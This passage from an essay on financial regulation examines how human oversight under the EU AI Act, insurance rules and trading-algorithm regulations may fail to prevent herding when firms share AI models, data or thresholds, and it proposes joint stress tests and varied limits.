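Article 14 could even make overseers at different banks more alike, because they all use tools designed by the developer. The EDPS recommends that systems show how confident they are in each output. Suppose five banks license the same credit-scoring system, and their loan officers review only applications for which its confidence is below 80%. If the system wrongly rejects seasonal workers with 95% confidence, no officer will look at their applications, and all five banks will refuse the same people even though each has an overseer with the power to reverse the decision. A bank could avoid this by also reviewing a random sample of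 applications. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the law's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

The European insurance authority, EIOPA, covers most other uses of AI in insurance in its August 2025 opinion on AI governance and risk management. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as software that prices car insurance. EIOPA expects insurers to match human oversight to the risk each system poses. This oversight can help an actuary find a mistake in her own company's prices, but it does not show her whether rivals have bought the same flawed data.

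Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 focuses more on governance than on individual decisions. The state introduced it for life insurers in 2023 and extended it to car and health insurers in 2025. It aims to prevent unfair discrimination caused by outside consumer data and the models that use them. Boards and senior managers must oversee a documented system of controls, and each insurer must keep an inventory of its data sources and models. The rule does not mention herding, but a regulator who compared the inventories could find, for example, that eight out of ten life insurers relied on the same vendor's score.

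### Trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets older and more detailed rules for trading algorithms. A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. It must limit the price, value and number of its orders. After a strategy has been repeated a set number of times, it must shut down until a designated member of staff restarts it. The trader in charge and an independent risk control function must monitor trading in real time. Their system must produce alerts within five seconds, and the firm must be ready to withdraw from the market in an orderly way.

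ESMA's non-binding briefing (ESMA, 2026) explains how national supervisors should apply these rules. It distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn traders but let them continue. If a computer chose an order's timing, price or quantity, ESMA counts it as algorithmic trading even when a person approved the order, so the rules still apply.

The briefing followed a review prompted by a flash crash in Nordic markets in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. British regulators reported in 2024 that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader overrode a warning about the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Hard blocks suit this kind of accident because the mistake was obvious and only one firm made it.

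The rules do less about mistakes that firms share. ESMA lets each firm choose its own limits, but gives all firms the same factors to consider, including volatility and liquidity. It also considers it good practice to update limits during the day as the market changes. Such updates are sensible for each firm, but limits that tighten when volatility rises may tighten at all firms at once, much like the volatility rules in Kohli's simulation.

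### Ten firms that follow every rule

Suppose ten firms each provide a tenth of the buy orders for a share. All have tested their algorithms, set hard and soft blocks, and appointed a trader and an independent risk officer to monitor them. Each firm has studied the same two years of prices and set an alert for a 3% fall. A large seller then pushes the price down by 3%, and all ten alerts go off within five seconds. At every firm, the trader and the risk officer agree to withdraw the firm's orders, which leaves no buy orders for the share.

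The regulation requires each firm to make sure that it can shut down its system without causing disorderly trading. A supervisor who inspected any one of the ten firms would find the right controls and an orderly withdrawal that removed only a tenth of the buy orders. Each firm's shutdown would have been harmless if the others had stayed. The firms all withdrew because of the same alert, not because they copied each other. If they had been funds with the same loss limit, their overseers would all have sold.

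Having two people monitor each algorithm does not reduce the error that firms share. Suppose each overseer's error has a variance of 1, and any two overseers' errors have a correlation of 0.7, whether or not they work for the same firm. Averaging two overseers' judgments cuts one firm's error variance from 1 to 0.85, but the variance of the average error across many firms is 0.7 with either one or two overseers per firm.

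Overseers could also all reject a model at once. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, point out that people are quick to abandon algorithms that make mistakes. If many banks relied on the same model and a serious error became public, their overseers might all use their power to disregard it at about the same time.

### Do overseers correct bad advice?

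Oversight can also fail because people do not recognise poor advice. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. Explaining how the algorithm worked and letting people use it for several rounds did not solve the problem. The article does not give the size of the effect, but the result is consistent with Sele and Chugunova's finding that participants were less likely to correct large errors than small ones. The article also mentions British child welfare experts who did correct an algorithm's mistakes, so whether people recognise poor advice probably depends on the task.

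The article's author therefore wanted the Act to require randomised trials of oversight before a high-risk system is used. If people could not prevent a system's biases, its developer would have to change it. The final Act does not require such trials. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that it is still hard to define effective oversight or how well an overseer must understand a system. A trial would avoid some of this difficulty by measuring how many errors people correct.

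But even a successful trial at each bank could miss a problem across banks. If reviewers at every bank overlook the same errors, those errors go uncorrected at all of them, as with the three lenders that shared a model. The banks would need to compare which errors their reviewers missed, as well as how many.

### A different purpose

Defenders of the AI Act can fairly reply that Article 14 is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not to prevent herding. The EDPS also treats oversight mainly as a protection for individuals. A borrower refused a loan because of a data-entry mistake needs someone with the authority to correct it, whatever other banks are doing. On this view, market-wide correlation is a separate problem that needs another instrument.

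The reply is weaker for the trading rules, because preventing disorderly markets is part of their purpose. It also does not justify a rule that corrects individual errors but makes overseers' decisions more alike, as shared warnings and confidence scores might. Still, it would be a mistake to weaken a borrower's right to human review just because that review does not make markets safer.

### Testing firms together

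One existing rule, *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, does require trading venues to monitor members' orders in aggregate as well as individually. In the example of the ten firms, an exchange would notice the buy orders disappearing only as it happened and only on its own platform.

A joint stress test could detect herding earlier. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch markets authority (AFM) recommends that firms and supervisors check whether AI models would react in the same way at once. Its example is a false post on X in April 2025 claiming that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 went from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, then fell back when the White House denied the story. AFM attributes this partly to trading models. But people were reading the same claim, and the index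 alone can't show how much of the buying came from software.

The Bank of England has already run a joint test of financial firms, although it was not about AI. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, the Bank asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same severe shock. It then worked out the combined effect of their answers and asked them again. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them, which no firm could have found by testing itself. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress.

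A similar test could measure the effect of oversight by asking each firm separately what its systems and its staff would do. Suppose the systems would sell $400 million of shares. Staff who cut that to $250 million would make the fall smaller, while staff who raised it to $600 million after seeing the first round's prices would make it worse. The test could mislead, because people who answer a questionnaire calmly may act differently in a crash.

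### Varying the thresholds

Once a supervisor knew each firm's threshold, it could ask some firms to change theirs. Suppose ten funds will each sell shares when the market has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the market by another 0.4 percentage points. If all ten have a threshold of 10%, they all sell and the fall grows to 14%. If their thresholds start at 10% and are half a point apart, the first sale takes the fall to only 10.4%, and the selling stops because the second fund's threshold is 10.5%.

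The benefit is less clear when firms stop buying instead of starting to sell. Suppose each of the ten firms in the earlier example buys $10 million of shares for every 1% that the price falls, until it reaches its limit. The table compares a shared limit with varied limits that have the same average.

| Shares sold to the firms | Price fall if all ten stop at 3% | Price fall if two firms stop at each of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% |
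|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | 1% |
| $180 million | 1.8% | 2% |
| $240 million | 2.4% | 3% |
| $280 million | 2.8% | 4% |
| $300 million | 3%, then no buyers | 5%, then no buyers |

The firms buy $300 million of shares in both cases, but the price falls further along the way when their limits vary. With a shared limit, trading looks healthy until every buyer leaves, whereas varied limits give an earlier warning. As the price gets worse, the seller may slow down or other investors may start buying.

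Supervisors would need more data to see where firms' limits bunch. ESMA already expects firms to count how often their limits stop an order. Supervisors could collect these counts, along with the thresholds and the time of each stop, and combine them with data on firms' positions and borrowing. Cecchetti and colleagues also call for better monitoring of borrowing and of links between firms, and suggest authorities may need a new way to share data. The thresholds should stay confidential, because traders who knew them could sell first, as some apparently did in October 1987. Authorities may also need power to act on what they find. The AFM wants a debate about whether current powers are enough when interactions between models disrupt trading.

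### Capital and limits on shared dependence

Cecchetti and colleagues' paper summarises their December 2025 report for an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. They write in their own names, not for the board. Their most urgent recommendation is to adjust capital and liquidity requirements for the speed and scale of AI. They think adjusting existing tools is probably enough to keep the system resilient, but risks such as the use of similar models may require more fundamental changes.

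Capital can give people time to wait, but it does not make firms' decisions more varied. A bank with $100 billion of assets, $10 billion of capital and a minimum ratio of 8% can lose about $2.2 billion before it must sell assets or raise money. With $12 billion of capital, it can lose about $4.3 billion. But if the regulator raises the minimum to 10% at the same time, the bank can again lose only about $2.2 billion. The extra capital therefore helps in a crash only if banks may use it then.

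Limiting how many firms rely on the same AI provider would address the cause more directly, but as with AI investment advice, it would do little unless the models make different mistakes. Suppose one provider serves 80% of firms and two others serve 10% each. A rule that left four providers with 25% each would cut the variance of the average error by about 62% if different providers' errors were independent, but by only about 10% if the errors had a correlation of 0.77, as in Spiro's test.

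Supervisors could create the same problem. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that authorities are likely to use only a few AI tools and may trust them too much. If every national supervisor used the same tool to look for herding, they could all miss the same cases.

### Can monitoring remove a shared risk?

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that human oversight cannot reduce the risk of herding by AI agents, which are systems that take actions instead of only making predictions. They argue that only structural changes made beforehand can reduce this risk. They work at the Federal Reserve, but their paper is preliminary and does not represent the Fed's views.

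The first part of the argument is about diversification. Suppose that each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance per year of an agent failure that costs $10 million. If the failures are independent, about 19 firms fail on average in the worst 1% of years, which costs about $0.2 million per firm across the group. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the worst 1% of years cost $10 million per firm. Adding more firms lowers the first figure but not the second, which Nagaraj and Lee call a floor.

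They also consider agents that respond to one another. In a simple model, each agent's chance of a harmful action is a baseline of 1% plus a fraction d of the group's average chance. The average is then 1% / (1 − d), which is 1.25% if d is 0.2 and 2.5% if d is 0.6. If agents defer to each other more under stress, they become more alike even without a shared shock. The same reasoning could apply to human overseers who pay more attention to other firms in a crisis.

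The last part concerns actions that nobody can undo. If irreversible failures happen at a rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−λT).

With λ at 0.02, that chance is about 18% over ten years. The formula does not include monitoring. Halving λ, for example by preventing agents from taking the most dangerous actions, reduces the chance to about 10%.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that review cannot intercept the irreversible action and that monitoring does not affect when that action happens. If both are true, it follows almost immediately that monitoring cannot help. Nagaraj and Lee also describe their numbers as illustrative and leave open how to estimate them from real markets.

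The assumptions fit some financial decisions better than others. An algorithm can complete thousands of trades before anyone reads an alert, and few of those trades can be reversed. But a loan officer can stop a bad loan before the bank pays it out, and an underwriter can refuse a risk before signing. This oversight is closer to what Nagaraj and Lee call prevention. If reviewers caught 30% of irreversible failures in advance, λ would fall to 0.014 and the ten-year chance to about 13%. They would probably catch fewer of the failures that affect every firm if they all used the same model to decide where to look.
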